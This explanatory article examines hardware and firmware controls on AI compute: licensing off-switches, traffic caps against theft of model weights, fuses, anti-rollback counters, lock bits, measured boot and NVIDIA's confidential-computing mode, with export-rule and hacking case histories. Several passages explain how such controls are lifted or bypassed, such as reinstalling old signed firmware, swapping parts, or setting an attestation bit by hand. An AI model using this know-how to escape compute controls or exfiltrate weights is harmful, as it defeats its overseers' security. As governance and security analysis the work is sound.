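# Reversible and irreversible controls on AI compute: what can be relaxed while running and what is locked at start-up

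## What it means for a control to be reversible

A control on AI compute is any mechanism that limits what AI hardware, or an AI system running on it, can do. The hardware is mostly accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The most common kind in large data centres is the graphics processor (GPU). Some controls are lines in a settings file that an administrator can change in seconds, while others are physical features of the chip and last as long as it does. Relaxing a control makes it permit more, and tightening it makes it permit less. A control is reversible to the extent that somebody can relax it after setting it, and that depends on several properties that vary independently.

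One purpose of such controls is to stop unlicensed use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that work at full speed only while they hold a valid licence, a signed message that allows a set amount of computation. A stolen or smuggled chip would soon become much less useful. Intel already sells some processor features on similar terms.

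Another purpose is to cap the size of a training run, or of the cluster of chips it uses. The largest models need thousands of accelerators with fast links between them, so a limit on those links would keep an unauthorised buyer from assembling a large enough cluster. The technical case for this is weak. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates chip-level networking limits as speculative, and developers keep finding ways to train over slow connections.

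Developers also want to limit what leaves a data centre, above all a model's weights, the large file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (May 2025) reports limits on the rate of outgoing traffic for this reason. Developers may also want to contain a system once it is in use. The same announcement describes classifiers that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block help with weapons of mass destruction. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for sites that must withstand attacks by the most capable states, would confine experiments run by AI models to environments separate from the weights.

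### From power-on to workload

All of these controls depend on the underlying hardware. NIST IR 8320, a report from the US standards agency, treats the physical platform as the first layer of protection and the basis for trust in every higher layer.

When an accelerator powers on, it runs a series of programs before it begins work. Each program checks the next before handing over to it, and a designer can place a control at any point in the series. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed public account of this sequence for NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA publishes little about the sequence, so the paper, written by outsiders, reconstructs it from driver code, patents and remarks by NVIDIA engineers. Some of the handovers inside the chip remain unclear.

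The H100 starts by running read-only code, fixed at manufacture, in a small security processor on the chip. This code checks the signature on that processor's firmware (the low-level code that a device runs before and beneath its operating system). On boards with an extra security controller, the controller independently makes the same check. The driver, a program on the host computer that operates the GPU, then places two more pieces of NVIDIA firmware, a loader and a resource manager, in memory and passes their signatures to the security processor. The security processor verifies the loader and starts it. The loader copies the resource manager into the GPU's own memory, verifies it and starts it. From then on, the resource manager runs the GPU, and the driver can submit a workload such as a training job.

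In this arrangement, called secure boot, each stage runs the next only if its signature is valid. Every later check depends on the read-only code and the stored key, which are the root of trust. A valid signature shows who approved a piece of firmware and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show how strict the settings are, so signed firmware boots whether its limits are generous or tight.

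A customer or regulator elsewhere cannot watch any of this happen, so they rely on remote attestation, in which the device signs a statement about the code and settings it is running. On the H100, the factory burns a unique secret into the chip, and the chip combines that secret with measurements of its firmware (short digital fingerprints) to derive the signing key. The verifier compares the statement's 64 records with reference values from NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates involved. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the newer Blackwell GPUs release the keys for a protected session only once the checks succeed. The measurement covers the software loaded at launch, so if an administrator can change a setting afterwards, a genuine statement may be out of date.

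### Five questions in place of two boxes

Whether a control is permanent and whether the user can change it are separate questions. A hardwired off-switch may be a permanent part of the chip and still depend on a licence that somebody renews every month. A software limit can be entirely beyond the user's control if only the manufacturer can sign a change to it. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* treats the two questions roughly as one, sorting controls into reversible software and irreversible hardware. It contrasts optional software under the user's control with a kill switch hardwired into a chip, which it calls "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

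Five questions distinguish these properties: who can relax the control, when they can do it, whether tightening is easier than relaxing, what happens when the control loses contact with its authority, and whether outsiders can see the setting.

Most computer security protects the machine's owner, so the owner is the natural person to have the power to relax it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that controls on compute imply a different threat, since the users themselves may be the attackers. Someone else must then hold that power. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives it to the manufacturer or a regulator, through a security module that blocks any chip without current firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence. O'Gara and colleagues also consider chips that would reject any update lacking the agreement of several countries.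 A full account of who can relax a control also includes people who can do so without permission, by stealing a signing key or defeating the hardware check.

A control may be reversible at runtime, at the next restart, after a signed update, after a hardware replacement, or never. These cases are roughly ordered by delay, and the traffic cap example below illustrates each one.

Tightening a control and relaxing it carry different risks. O'Gara and colleagues discuss an adjustable cap on how many other chips an accelerator may exchange data with. A trusted authority must approve any change, and the chips check the cap periodically and cut back communication if it has fallen. The researchers are concerned about an attacker sending a false instruction to raise the cap. A false instruction to lower it would do real harm by halting somebody's work, but a later correction can usually end that harm.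 Designers therefore have reason to make tightening quick and relaxing slow, at least where an outage is tolerable. It may not be tolerable for a model that runs an essential service.

Contact with the authority will fail sooner or later, through an outage, a dispute or a cut cable. A fail-closed control then stops the work, and a fail-open one lets it continue. Ansari describes a RAND proposal for an intermediate setting, in which a GPU with an expired licence drops to 1% of its performance. The choice is harder at highly secure sites. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues cuts the protected network off from all external networks, but Gu and colleagues traced the H100's attestation check and found that it sends queries to NVIDIA's online services. A site that wants both isolation and attestation must decide beforehand who will answer those queries inside the protected network and what the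 chips may do if no answer comes.

A promise to keep a limit in place gives a rival little assurance if the rival cannot tell whether the limit still holds. Attestation can expose a setting only if the device measures it, and some settings are hard to read even from the host computer. Gu and colleagues used the host to scan the H100's control registers, the small storage cells that configure the chip. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the fields returned a value. In the protected mode, which shields a customer's data from whoever runs the machine, only 0.02% did, or 1,042 fields, and the researchers, who lacked NVIDIA's documentation, could not establish what those fields do. This concealment hinders an honest auditor on the machine as much as a hostile administrator.

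### One traffic cap, built four ways

A cap on the traffic that leaves a data centre hampers a thief far more than it hampers customers, because model weights are very large and much legitimate output is small. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* sets out this reasoning and identifies the main uncertainty as the ratio between a model's size and everything it will ever generate. Its guesses are a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply force thieves to break the building's physical security, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

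Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the bandwidth cap is 10 megabits per second. Copying them out would take about nine days, even if a thief had the whole connection. At 10 gigabits per second, the same copy would take a little over 13 minutes. The protection therefore depends heavily on how long an attacker needs to lift the cap and how long it stays lifted. The lifting times below are rough estimates based on the steps involved, not measurements.

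The simplest reversible control is a cap on traffic set in the gateway's configuration. Any administrator with the right permissions can lift the cap in seconds while the system is running, and so can an intruder who obtains those permissions. The cap can be tightened just as quickly. Anthropic describes security systems that block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company also reserved the option to remove or adjust its wider set of protections if the model proved not to need them, which is easier when the controls are adjustable.

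If the gateway reads the cap only at start-up, an administrator who wants a higher cap must edit the stored value and restart the machine. That takes minutes for one gateway and perhaps hours for a fleet with jobs in progress. Service stops during the restart, so colleagues are likely to notice. But if the same administrator controls the stored value, the lock adds only this delay and interruption. Similarly, the H100 GPU can store its protected-mode setting in an attached memory chip, and a change to the setting takes effect only after the next reset. Gu and colleagues report that the hardware can trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the host can see that memory again. Someone who turned off the protection this way would find the data erased.

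If the cap is written into signed firmware, local administrators cannot raise it. Only the holder of the signing key can, by issuing a new version with a higher cap, which the gateway accepts at its next secure boot. An emergency release might take hours if the signer is willing and has a tested build ready. Ordinary testing and rollout would take days or weeks, and an unwilling signer can refuse indefinitely. The weakness is that anyone with a copy of an old signed version with a loose cap can install it, even after the signer no longer wants it used, unless the device keeps a version counter that blocks earlier releases.

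In the last version, a fused value, the manufacturer sets the cap in on-chip bits that can be written only once. Nobody can lift the cap on that chip, but the operator can replace the part, which takes perhaps an hour if a compatible spare with a higher cap is in stock. If no such part exists, somebody has to design one, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop. The cap is therefore irreversible for the chip, but the site can still reverse it by replacing hardware. To make it irreversible for the site too, the designer would have to block the swap, for instance by pairing components so that they stop working with any others, a measure that O'Gara and colleagues mention against reassembled graphics cards. The designer would also have to block every other way for the site to escape the cap.

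A physical limit does not have to be permanent. Redwood Research suggests using outgoing cables that can carry data only at a limited rate. Anyone with a faster cable and access to the room could remove this limit in minutes, so its strength depends on the locks and guards around it.

### An irreversible control and an irreversible effect

A control can be reversible even when the results of relaxing it are not. If an administrator lifts the configuration-line cap and restores it 15 minutes later, the setting will be exactly as it was, but the one-terabyte file may already be in another country.

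Orders that disable hardware have the same asymmetry. O'Gara and colleagues list possible responses to tampering that include deleting the key a GPU needs to start, blowing fuses, and breaking the chip with heat, acid or high voltage. An operator might be able to switch such a response on and off every day, and the control would count as fully adjustable until it was triggered. Deleting a key is the mildest of these responses, since a manufacturer that kept a copy might be able to revive the chip, whereas a shattered chip can't be recovered. O'Gara and colleagues add that even a small rate of false alerts from tamper-detecting enclosures would cause trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips.

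A permanent cap, by contrast, may do no lasting harm. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues limits traffic out of the enclosures that hold model weights, and requires staff to move anything larger on encrypted physical media. If the operator fused that limit into the gateway, staff could still use the physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites may be infeasible under the rule, but that loss would end when the operator retired the gateway. For accelerators, at least, O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of around three years.

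Permanence is most harmful when the fixed part is faulty. Ansari notes that cryptographic methods built into hardware cannot be updated when standards change. If a method is dropped because someone has found a weakness in it, every chip of that design has that weakness until it is replaced with new hardware.

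## Controls written permanently into the chip

A permanent control must store its value on the chip in a way that prevents anyone from restoring an earlier value. Chip designers ordinarily use mask ROM, fuses or antifuses for this. Software cannot undo any of them, but they differ in who sets the value and how much can still change afterwards.

### How a chip holds a value for good

A factory builds a chip layer by layer, projecting light through patterned plates called masks to mark where each wire and transistor goes. Mask ROM is memory whose contents are part of that pattern. Each bit sits where two wires cross, and the chip reads a one if the mask puts a connection there and a zero if it doesn't. The chip has no circuit for writing to this memory, so to change even one bit, the manufacturer has to make a new mask and produce new chips. Chips already sold keep the old contents. All chips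 made from one set of masks hold identical contents, so mask ROM is suitable for start-up code but can't store a serial number, which must be different on each chip.

Fuses and antifuses let someone set a value after the chip is manufactured. A fuse starts as a thin conducting link. To write it, the chip drives a strong current through the link until the material shifts or melts and its resistance jumps. An antifuse starts as a thin insulating layer, and a high voltage creates a conducting path through it. In both cases, a sensing circuit later measures the resistance and reads an unaltered element as a zero and an altered one as a one. Writing physically damages the element, and the chip cannot repair it.

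This makes each bit one-way but does not fix the whole value. If a row of four fuses reads 0101, someone with access to the writing circuit can still change it to 0111 or 1111, but never to 0001. The direction a control can move therefore depends on how the designer encodes it. If eight fuses set a speed limit and each blown fuse lowers the limit by an eighth, the limit can be tightened but never relaxed. If each blown fuse raises the limit instead, it can only be loosened. The designer can prevent any further change by adding a fuse that, once blown, disables the writing circuit.

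Many chips also copy their fuse values into ordinary registers at power-on, and the rest of the chip reads the copy. If software can overwrite those registers, or an attacker can disrupt the copying with a well-timed voltage spike, the control fails even though the fuse is intact.

### A public key in the mask

The choice between mask ROM and antifuses matters most for the key used to check signatures. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes an off-switch that lets a chip run only while it receives signed licences. The chip checks each licence with a public key, which can verify signatures but not produce them. Petrie would hardwire this key in mask ROM.

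Petrie prefers mask ROM to antifuses for storing the public key because antifuses can be misconfigured. Somebody has to write them after manufacture, and a careless or dishonest worker could write the wrong key. The chip would then accept licences from whoever held the matching private key, and every later check would pass. Mask ROM removes that step. Its contents are the same on every chip, and a well-equipped laboratory can read them by imaging the chip, but neither is a problem for a public key. Petrie chooses antifuses where the design needs secrets, as in one variant of the off-switch that relies on 256-bit secret keys shared in advance with the licensing authority. Those keys should differ from one part of a chip to another.

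Identical contents also make chips easier to inspect. Petrie suggests that auditors take apart and image a statistical sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. A modest sample can reveal a good deal about a key that comes from a shared mask, but much less about keys written into each chip separately.

A drawback of a hardwired key is that it cannot be replaced if a thief obtains the matching private key. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft exposes only some of them. This is hard to combine with storing the key in mask ROM, because each new key requires changing at least one mask, and masks for the most advanced chips are expensive. A manufacturer could hardwire several keys and use fuses to select one for each batch, but setting the fuses means writing to the chip after manufacture, which partly restores the risk Petrie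 wanted to remove.

The signature method is as fixed as the key. Petrie proposes building several methods into every chip, so that breaking one does not unlock the whole chip. Some should withstand quantum computers, and ideally some would use no cryptography. The chip has room for them because the circuits are tiny. Petrie estimates about 40,000 transistors for one checking block, compared with 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100, so even 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of the chip.

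### Counters that only rise

Fuses can also hold an anti-rollback counter, which stops a device from accepting old signed firmware. The manufacturer puts a release number inside the signed part of the firmware, and the number of blown fuses in a row on the chip sets the lowest release number it will accept. At start-up, the boot code verifies the signature and counts the blown fuses. If the firmware's release number is lower than the count, the chip refuses to run it. Suppose release 6 has a security flaw and release 7 fixes it. Once release 7 is installed and working, the chip blows its seventh fuse, and from then on it rejects release 6 even though its signature is valid.

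Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, calls this counter a ratchet and points out that a chip last updated before the flawed release will accept that release indefinitely, unless someone advances its counter. Petrie proposes that the factory advance the counter on new chips and that owners be asked to advance it on old ones. Owners would prove they had done so through remote attestation, because the owner of a restricted chip may well prefer the old firmware. NVIDIA's H100 product brief, which Petrie quotes, lists rollback protection among the chip's security features.

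The supply of fuses is also limited. Petrie guesses that existing chips have tens or hundreds of spare bits. A counter that advanced every month would use 60 of them in five years, so a manufacturer has reason to advance it only when a release fixes a serious vulnerability. New chips can be designed with more. Petrie's later paper allots about 2,000 antifuses to an off-switch that counts daily licences over five years.

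That paper also notes that writing an antifuse in such a counter takes a high voltage from a source outside the memory, which an attacker might disable. The count still couldn't fall, but stopping it from rising is enough for the attacker. The counter can also hurt honest owners. If release 7 crashes their machines, they can't go back to release 6 and must wait for the manufacturer to sign release 8.

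### Fixed and programmable limits in US export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a US Commerce Department rule issued that October, required a licence to send certain advanced chips to China. A chip had to meet two thresholds to fall under the main entry. Its processing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, had to reach 4,800. The second threshold covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from other chips, excluding memory, so a chip limited to a lower rate still met it if reprogramming could raise the rate to that level.

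Without the words about programming, a manufacturer could have complied by shipping an unchanged chip with a driver that held its links to a lower speed. Read literally, the wording also rules out relying on a limit in signed firmware, since the manufacturer could always sign a looser version, but the rule does not specify whose ability to reprogram the chip counts. The rule also did not require anyone to open the chip and inspect it. For the transfer rate, a technical note relies on the manufacturer's own manuals and brochures, and the highest figure in them counts.

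Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 accelerator for Chinese customers. It kept the A100's processing power but cut the transfer rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In November 2022 Nvidia told Reuters that the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". In that statement, which closely followed the wording of the rule, Nvidia did not say whether it had blown fuses, left out wiring or relied on firmware that only it could sign. These methods would give very different levels of assurance to a government that did not trust the company.

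The limit's durability made little difference. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that chips below the old thresholds could be nearly as useful for training AI models, and changed the test. The strictest tier now covered any chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more, whatever the speed of its links. It also covered chips scoring 1,600 or more whose processing power was high for their area. The A800 had the same score as the A100, 4,992, so its slower links no longer exempted it. (In one reply to commenters, the bureau says it retained the transfer-rate parameter, but the revised control text has no such parameter.) An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the density measure was meant to stop buyers from combining smaller chips to reach similar performance.

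The 2023 rule also records a complaint about chips whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture. One commenter pointed out that such a chip has no inherent rate of calculation or communication to compare with a threshold. The bureau considered writing a practical guide but decided to simplify the calculation instead.

More recently, the government has asked for evidence beyond the manufacturer's marketing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. One condition is independent testing in the United States to verify the chip's performance. This shows how fast the chip runs when tested, but finding out whether later firmware could make it faster requires knowledge of its design.

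A draft rule from early 2026 would have relied on software that the customer runs. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on 5 March that even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips might need a licence. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter, a company such as Nvidia or AMD, would have had to monitor the chips, and the customer would have had to agree to use software that stopped them from being linked into a cluster. This is a weak technical barrier because the software restricts the same party that runs it, so most of the assurance would have come from the monitoring.

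Freifeld, also for Reuters, reported that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, and Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that a government website recorded the withdrawal. A different rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) concern remote access to data centres, additional destinations and chip manufacturing, and none of them requires anti-clustering software. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, with more than 12 million points of combined processing performance, or about 2,400 A100s. Linked data centres count together. Nothing in the chip enforces this legal threshold,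 so the government can change it by amending the rule.

### A limit that software could lift

Nvidia had earlier tried to restrict its own products with a programmable limit. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards faster than shops could stock them. Miners earn money by making many guesses, called hashes, so a card's hash rate largely determines its value to them. Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limit that detected Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half, from somewhat under 50 million hashes per second to about 25 million or less. It later sold other cards with similar limits under the label Lite Hash Rate.

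| Date | Event | Mining speed, as a share of the unrestricted rate |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia releases the RTX 3060 with the limit | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia mistakenly publishes a developer driver without the limit | Up to 100% on some RTX 3060 systems |
| May 2021 | Nvidia extends the limit to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards | About 50% |
| August 2021 | Outside developers partly overcome the limit | About 70% |
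| May 2022 | Outside developers announce that they have fully overcome it | About 100% |
| October 2022 | Nvidia's own driver removes the limit | 100% |

Nvidia had said that outsiders could not remove the RTX 3060's mining limit because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware authenticated one another. This gave no protection when Nvidia itself accidentally issued a driver without the limit in March 2021. The company withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and Nvidia re-established the limit only on RTX 3060 cards made from May onwards. An anti-rollback counter that covered drivers could have blocked the faulty driver on any card whose owner installed a later one, but miners had good reason not to update.

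Outsiders took a little over 14 months from the first release to defeat the mining limit completely. It is risky to assume that a control on AI chips would last about as long. The mining limit had to distinguish one kind of work from another, a difficulty that Petrie (2024) notes is avoided by a mechanism that simply switches a chip on or off. But the miners were private individuals and small firms, and a government trying to unlock accelerators could spend far more.

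Nvidia also benefited from being able to lift the mining limit. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which made the limit almost useless, and Nvidia removed it with one driver release. If Nvidia had built the detector into the silicon, the detector would have been permanent, as would any slowdowns it caused in programs misclassified as mining.

### When the fixed part is wrong

The Tegra X1 is an Nvidia processor best known for its use in the Nintendo Switch. In April 2018 Kate Temkin and the ReSwitched group disclosed a flaw in its boot ROM, the read-only code that runs first. The code mishandled certain USB messages in a recovery mode, which let someone with physical access to the device run their own program before any signature check. The console also used fuses as an anti-rollback counter, but it checked them later in start-up, so they gave no protection against this attack.

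Nvidia had foreseen that the boot ROM might need correcting, so the chip could hold a few small patches in fuses, which the boot code would apply as it ran. But before each console left the factory, the manufacturer blew a locking fuse to stop attackers from tampering with the fuses, and this also prevented anyone from adding a patch to repair the flaw. Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million consoles by the end of March 2018. Later units left the factory with the flaw corrected, but it cannot be fixed in the consoles already sold.

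The attack required physical access, which should partly reassure an owner worried about remote intruders. But if a regulator relies on the chip's controls to restrict the company that houses it, that company already has physical access and could use a flaw like this to get at everything that start-up was supposed to protect.

Intel's Boot Guard lets a computer maker burn a fingerprint of its public key into fuses, and the machine then runs only early firmware that traces back to that key. In May 2023, the security company Binarly reported that files stolen from the Taiwanese manufacturer MSI and then published contained private Boot Guard keys for more than 100 MSI products. The chips worked as intended, but anyone with the files could sign firmware that those machines would accept as MSI's. MSI could not switch the machines to a new key because the old key's fingerprint was permanently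 burned into the fuses. An anti-rollback counter would not have helped either, since an attacker with the key could put any release number in the firmware before signing it.

A designer can prepare for the theft of a key by building several keys into the chip at manufacture, each with a fuse that can retire it. If someone steals the first key, the owner blows its fuse and the chip uses the second. The H100 brief that Petrie quotes lists key revocation alongside rollback protection, so accelerators already have something similar. But the number of spares is fixed at manufacture, and a company that keeps all its private keys in one place may lose them in one theft. Revocation also requires someone to blow the fuse in each machine, which an owner who wants to use the stolen key won't do.

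AMD's server processors have a permanent control, Platform Secure Boot, that can cause problems even without any flaw or theft. When a processor first starts in a server whose maker has enabled the feature, it burns a fingerprint of that maker's key into its own fuses. After that, it will start only with firmware signed by the same maker. In 2020, the trade publication ServeTheHome used Dell servers to illustrate the consequences. A processor taken from one of them would not work in another company's board, and a second-hand buyer could not tell this by looking at it.

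The feature stops a tampered board from running its own firmware on the processor, as AMD intended. But one ordinary start-up locks the processor permanently, possibly before the owner knows about the lock. If an accelerator similarly fused itself to the first authority that licensed it, a later change of owner, country or regulator might leave nobody able to authorise the chip, even though it still worked. Petrie's mask-ROM key has the further advantage that nobody can set it by accident, although it binds the chip to one authority just as firmly.

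### How long a mistake in silicon lasts

A fault that can't be patched stays in use until other hardware replaces the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates how long such a changeover takes. The paper is about adding a new processor, called flexHEG, that would sit with an accelerator and check its work against agreed rules, but the same arithmetic applies to removing faulty hardware.

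Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the change into all leading accelerator designs. They call this rough, and note that Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedule and that some sources give three years for a major change. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the old generation of chips to stop being useful in frontier AI development after a new one launches. That range comes from the research institute Epoch AI's work on Nvidia's installed computing power. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. If engineers found a fault in January 2027 and began correcting it immediately, faulty chips would drop out of frontier work between about September 2030 and the end of 2034.

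Both parts could be shorter or longer for a real fault. One year may be too pessimistic as a minimum for the first part, because correcting a few bits of mask ROM is a much smaller job than adding a processor. If the factory can still write patches into fuses, as with later Tegra units, new chips may need only weeks. The second part is harder to shorten. It depends on how fast developers buy new chips, because old ones become irrelevant to frontier work when they make up a small share of the total. Petrie and Aarne warn that displacement will take longer if growth in installed computing power slows, and they doubt that the present rate can continue far past 2030, when AI would begin to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

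The estimate also covers only frontier development. A chip that no longer matters for training the largest models can still run existing models or train smaller ones, possibly for a new owner in another country. If the control was meant to prevent such use, the fault remains a problem for as long as the chips work.

For comparison, Petrie (2024) guesses that a manufacturer could develop a robust licensing scheme in firmware in about six months and deploy it within a year, including on chips it had already sold. Correcting such firmware would presumably take less time. The flexHEG range is roughly four to eight times as long as even the full year.

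## Settings locked at each start-up

A boot-locked control is a setting that start-up code writes and then locks. Later software cannot relax it until the machine restarts, which may be hours on a laptop or months on a server. The owner can correct the control at the next restart, whereas a manufacturer needs years to replace a faulty chip design.

### The lock bit

A lock bit is a single bit in a hardware register. Firmware that runs early in start-up writes a setting into the register and then sets the lock bit to one. After that, the circuit that handles writes to the register rejects or ignores them until a reset returns the bit to zero. It does this whatever the source of the write, so having administrator rights or control of the operating system makes no difference.

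Intel's processors have a feature-control register whose settings can be locked at each start-up. Among other things, it controls the virtualisation instructions, which let one program run and supervise entire operating systems. Malware could use these instructions to hide beneath the operating system, so some owners want them off. According to Intel's programmer's manual (2023), bit 0 of the register is the lock, and bits 1 and 2 permit virtualisation in different circumstances. The instruction that starts virtualisation fails while the lock bit is zero. Setting the bit to one makes every write to the register fail until a power-up reset.

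This makes the register fail-closed, since nobody can use virtualisation until it is locked. On the Linux kernel developers' mailing list, Paolo Bonzini asked why an operating system should lock the register if the firmware had not (LKML, 2019). The reply was that none of the permissions takes effect until the register is locked. A patch by Christopherson (2019) accordingly made Linux lock the register wherever it exists, so that the rest of the kernel could rely on its contents. If the firmware leaves the register unlocked, the operating system therefore chooses the setting for that session.

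Not every reset clears the lock. Intel's *Model-Specific Registers (MSRs)*, an older chapter of the manual, notes that the locked contents survive a reset if the power supply stays good throughout. In Xen-devel's *VMX disabled by Feature Control MSR* (2006), a thread among developers of the Xen virtualisation software, an Intel engineer told a user that clearing the bit would not work and advised enabling virtualisation in the firmware's setup menu, then doing a hard reset. Anyone who can open that menu can therefore relax the control in a few minutes.

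Another lock protects system-management memory, a region that the firmware reserves for its own routines, such as power control, and hides from the operating system. Code in this region has more privileges than the operating system, so an intruder who could write there would control the machine. Intel's datasheet for its eighth-generation processors describes two bits in a register that protect the region. During start-up, the firmware sets an "open" bit that makes the memory visible and copies its routines in. It then sets the lock bit, which clears the open bit and makes the whole register read-only. Ordinary software can set this lock, but only a full reset clears it, and the datasheet specifies that the lock applies even to the firmware that set it.

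AMD's processors have an equivalent. In *Disable SMM on K8 platforms*, developers of the open-source firmware LinuxBIOS quoted AMD's guide, which gives a reset as the only way to unlock the registers. Their firmware did not use system-management memory, but one developer proposed locking it so that nobody else could use it. The same developer was not sure the lock was impossible to clear, because manuals had left things out before. A regulator relying on a lock bit has the same difficulty, since the evidence that it works is usually the manufacturer's description.

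Intel (2026), a datasheet for a newer processor family, extends the idea to the system-management routines themselves. Start-up code sets a policy for what these privileged routines may access, then locks it for the rest of the session.

### Recording what happened during start-up

A lock bit holds a setting in place but does not tell a distant party what the setting is. Measured boot provides a record that software cannot rewrite. Before each stage of start-up hands over to the next, it computes a measurement of the next stage's code or settings and sends it to a protected register. On most PCs and servers, the register is in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. It can only submit a measurement, which the chip combines with what is already there:

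new value = hash(old value, measurement)

A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length number, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. The table shows two start-ups of the same machine, one with its traffic cap on and one with it off.

| Step | Register with the cap on | Register with the cap off |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Measure the firmware | A = hash(0, firmware) | A = hash(0, firmware) |
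| 2. Measure the setting | B = hash(A, "cap on") | X = hash(A, "cap off") |
| 3. Measure the operating-system loader | C = hash(B, loader) | Y = hash(X, loader) |

A remote verifier that requires the cap expects C. On the machine with the cap off, the register holds Y, and an intruder who wants it to hold C must find a measurement *m* for which hash(Y, *m*) = C. With the common SHA-256 function, that would take about 2<sup>256</sup> guesses. Submitting "cap on" late doesn't help, because hash(Y, "cap on") is a new value that differs from both B and C. Nor can the intruder go back to A and repeat the last two steps correctly, since getting from Y to A is just as hard as getting from Y to C. Only a reset returns the register to zero, and the firmware then measures the setting again. (TPMs do have a few registers that software can reset for special purposes, but the ones that record start-up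 are not among them.)

Measured boot only records settings, so a machine with a loosened setting can still run unless something acts on the record. A verifier can reject the machine, or the TPM can hold a disk-encryption key and release it only when the register has the expected value. If an administrator turns the cap off an hour after start-up, the register still holds C, the value recorded at start-up. The firmware can prevent this mismatch by measuring the setting and locking it with a lock bit before any untrusted code runs, which keeps the record accurate until the next reset.

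### Confidential-computing mode on NVIDIA GPUs

The protected mode of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, which NVIDIA calls confidential computing, combines a stored setting, a required reset and a signed record. The customer works inside a confidential virtual machine, and the main processor shields that machine's memory from the company that runs the server.

The operator of the host machine sets the confidential computing mode. NVIDIA describes three options: off, on, and a developer mode that follows the same workflow as "on" but with the security protections disabled. The host switches between them with commands sent over PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU. Operators of large clusters often use Kubernetes, a program that distributes work across machines. According to NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode*, a Kubernetes administrator can choose a default mode for the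 whole cluster, which is "on" unless changed, and override it for one machine with a label. Anyone with permission to edit that label can therefore request a different mode.

The new mode takes effect after a function-level reset, which restarts the GPU without restarting the rest of the server. In Lenovo Press' *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers*, the command that changes the mode also requests the reset, and the new setting persists through reboots and power cycles. Intel's feature-control register, by contrast, starts at zero after a power-up reset, so the firmware must set it again each time.

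When the GPU starts in the protected mode, its hardware blocks the host from the protected part of GPU memory. The driver in the customer's virtual machine then sets up encryption keys with the GPU and requests the signed report. The GPU's measurement slots support the same kind of hashing as a TPM register, so later software can add to a record but cannot overwrite it. The report's verifier can run inside the customer's virtual machine or on a separate server. Customers who would rather not rely on a check made on the rented machine can use the separate server.

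In release notes for its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA (2025) explains that in the full protected mode the driver accepts no work until a "GPU-Ready" bit is set. The attestation software sets the bit after a successful check, but users can also set it by hand. In developer mode the bit is set from the start, and the GPU is clearly identifiable as being in that mode and fails attestation. The check protects a customer who wants to be sure of the machine before sending data to it. A regulator checking on that customer would get little from it, because the customer could skip the check and set the bit. The regulator would need to withhold something, such as a key to encrypted model weights, until it had itself verified the attestation report.

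The operator can still turn the protection off at any time and run its own jobs without it. The reset wipes the GPU's memory, so the operator gains no access to the earlier work. The next attestation fails, so the operator cannot pass the machine off as protected.

If the driver shuts down, it loses the session keys, and the GPU must be reset before the two can establish new ones. NVIDIA therefore tells customers to keep the driver loaded even when the GPU is idle.

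A verifier also needs to know which protected mode is running. The release notes describe a single-GPU mode and, for servers with eight Hopper GPUs, a mode called Protected PCIe. Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the processor but not traffic between GPUs. It cannot replace its encryption keys during a session, so NVIDIA's fix is to shut down the virtual machine and relaunch it.

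### How a start-up lock fails

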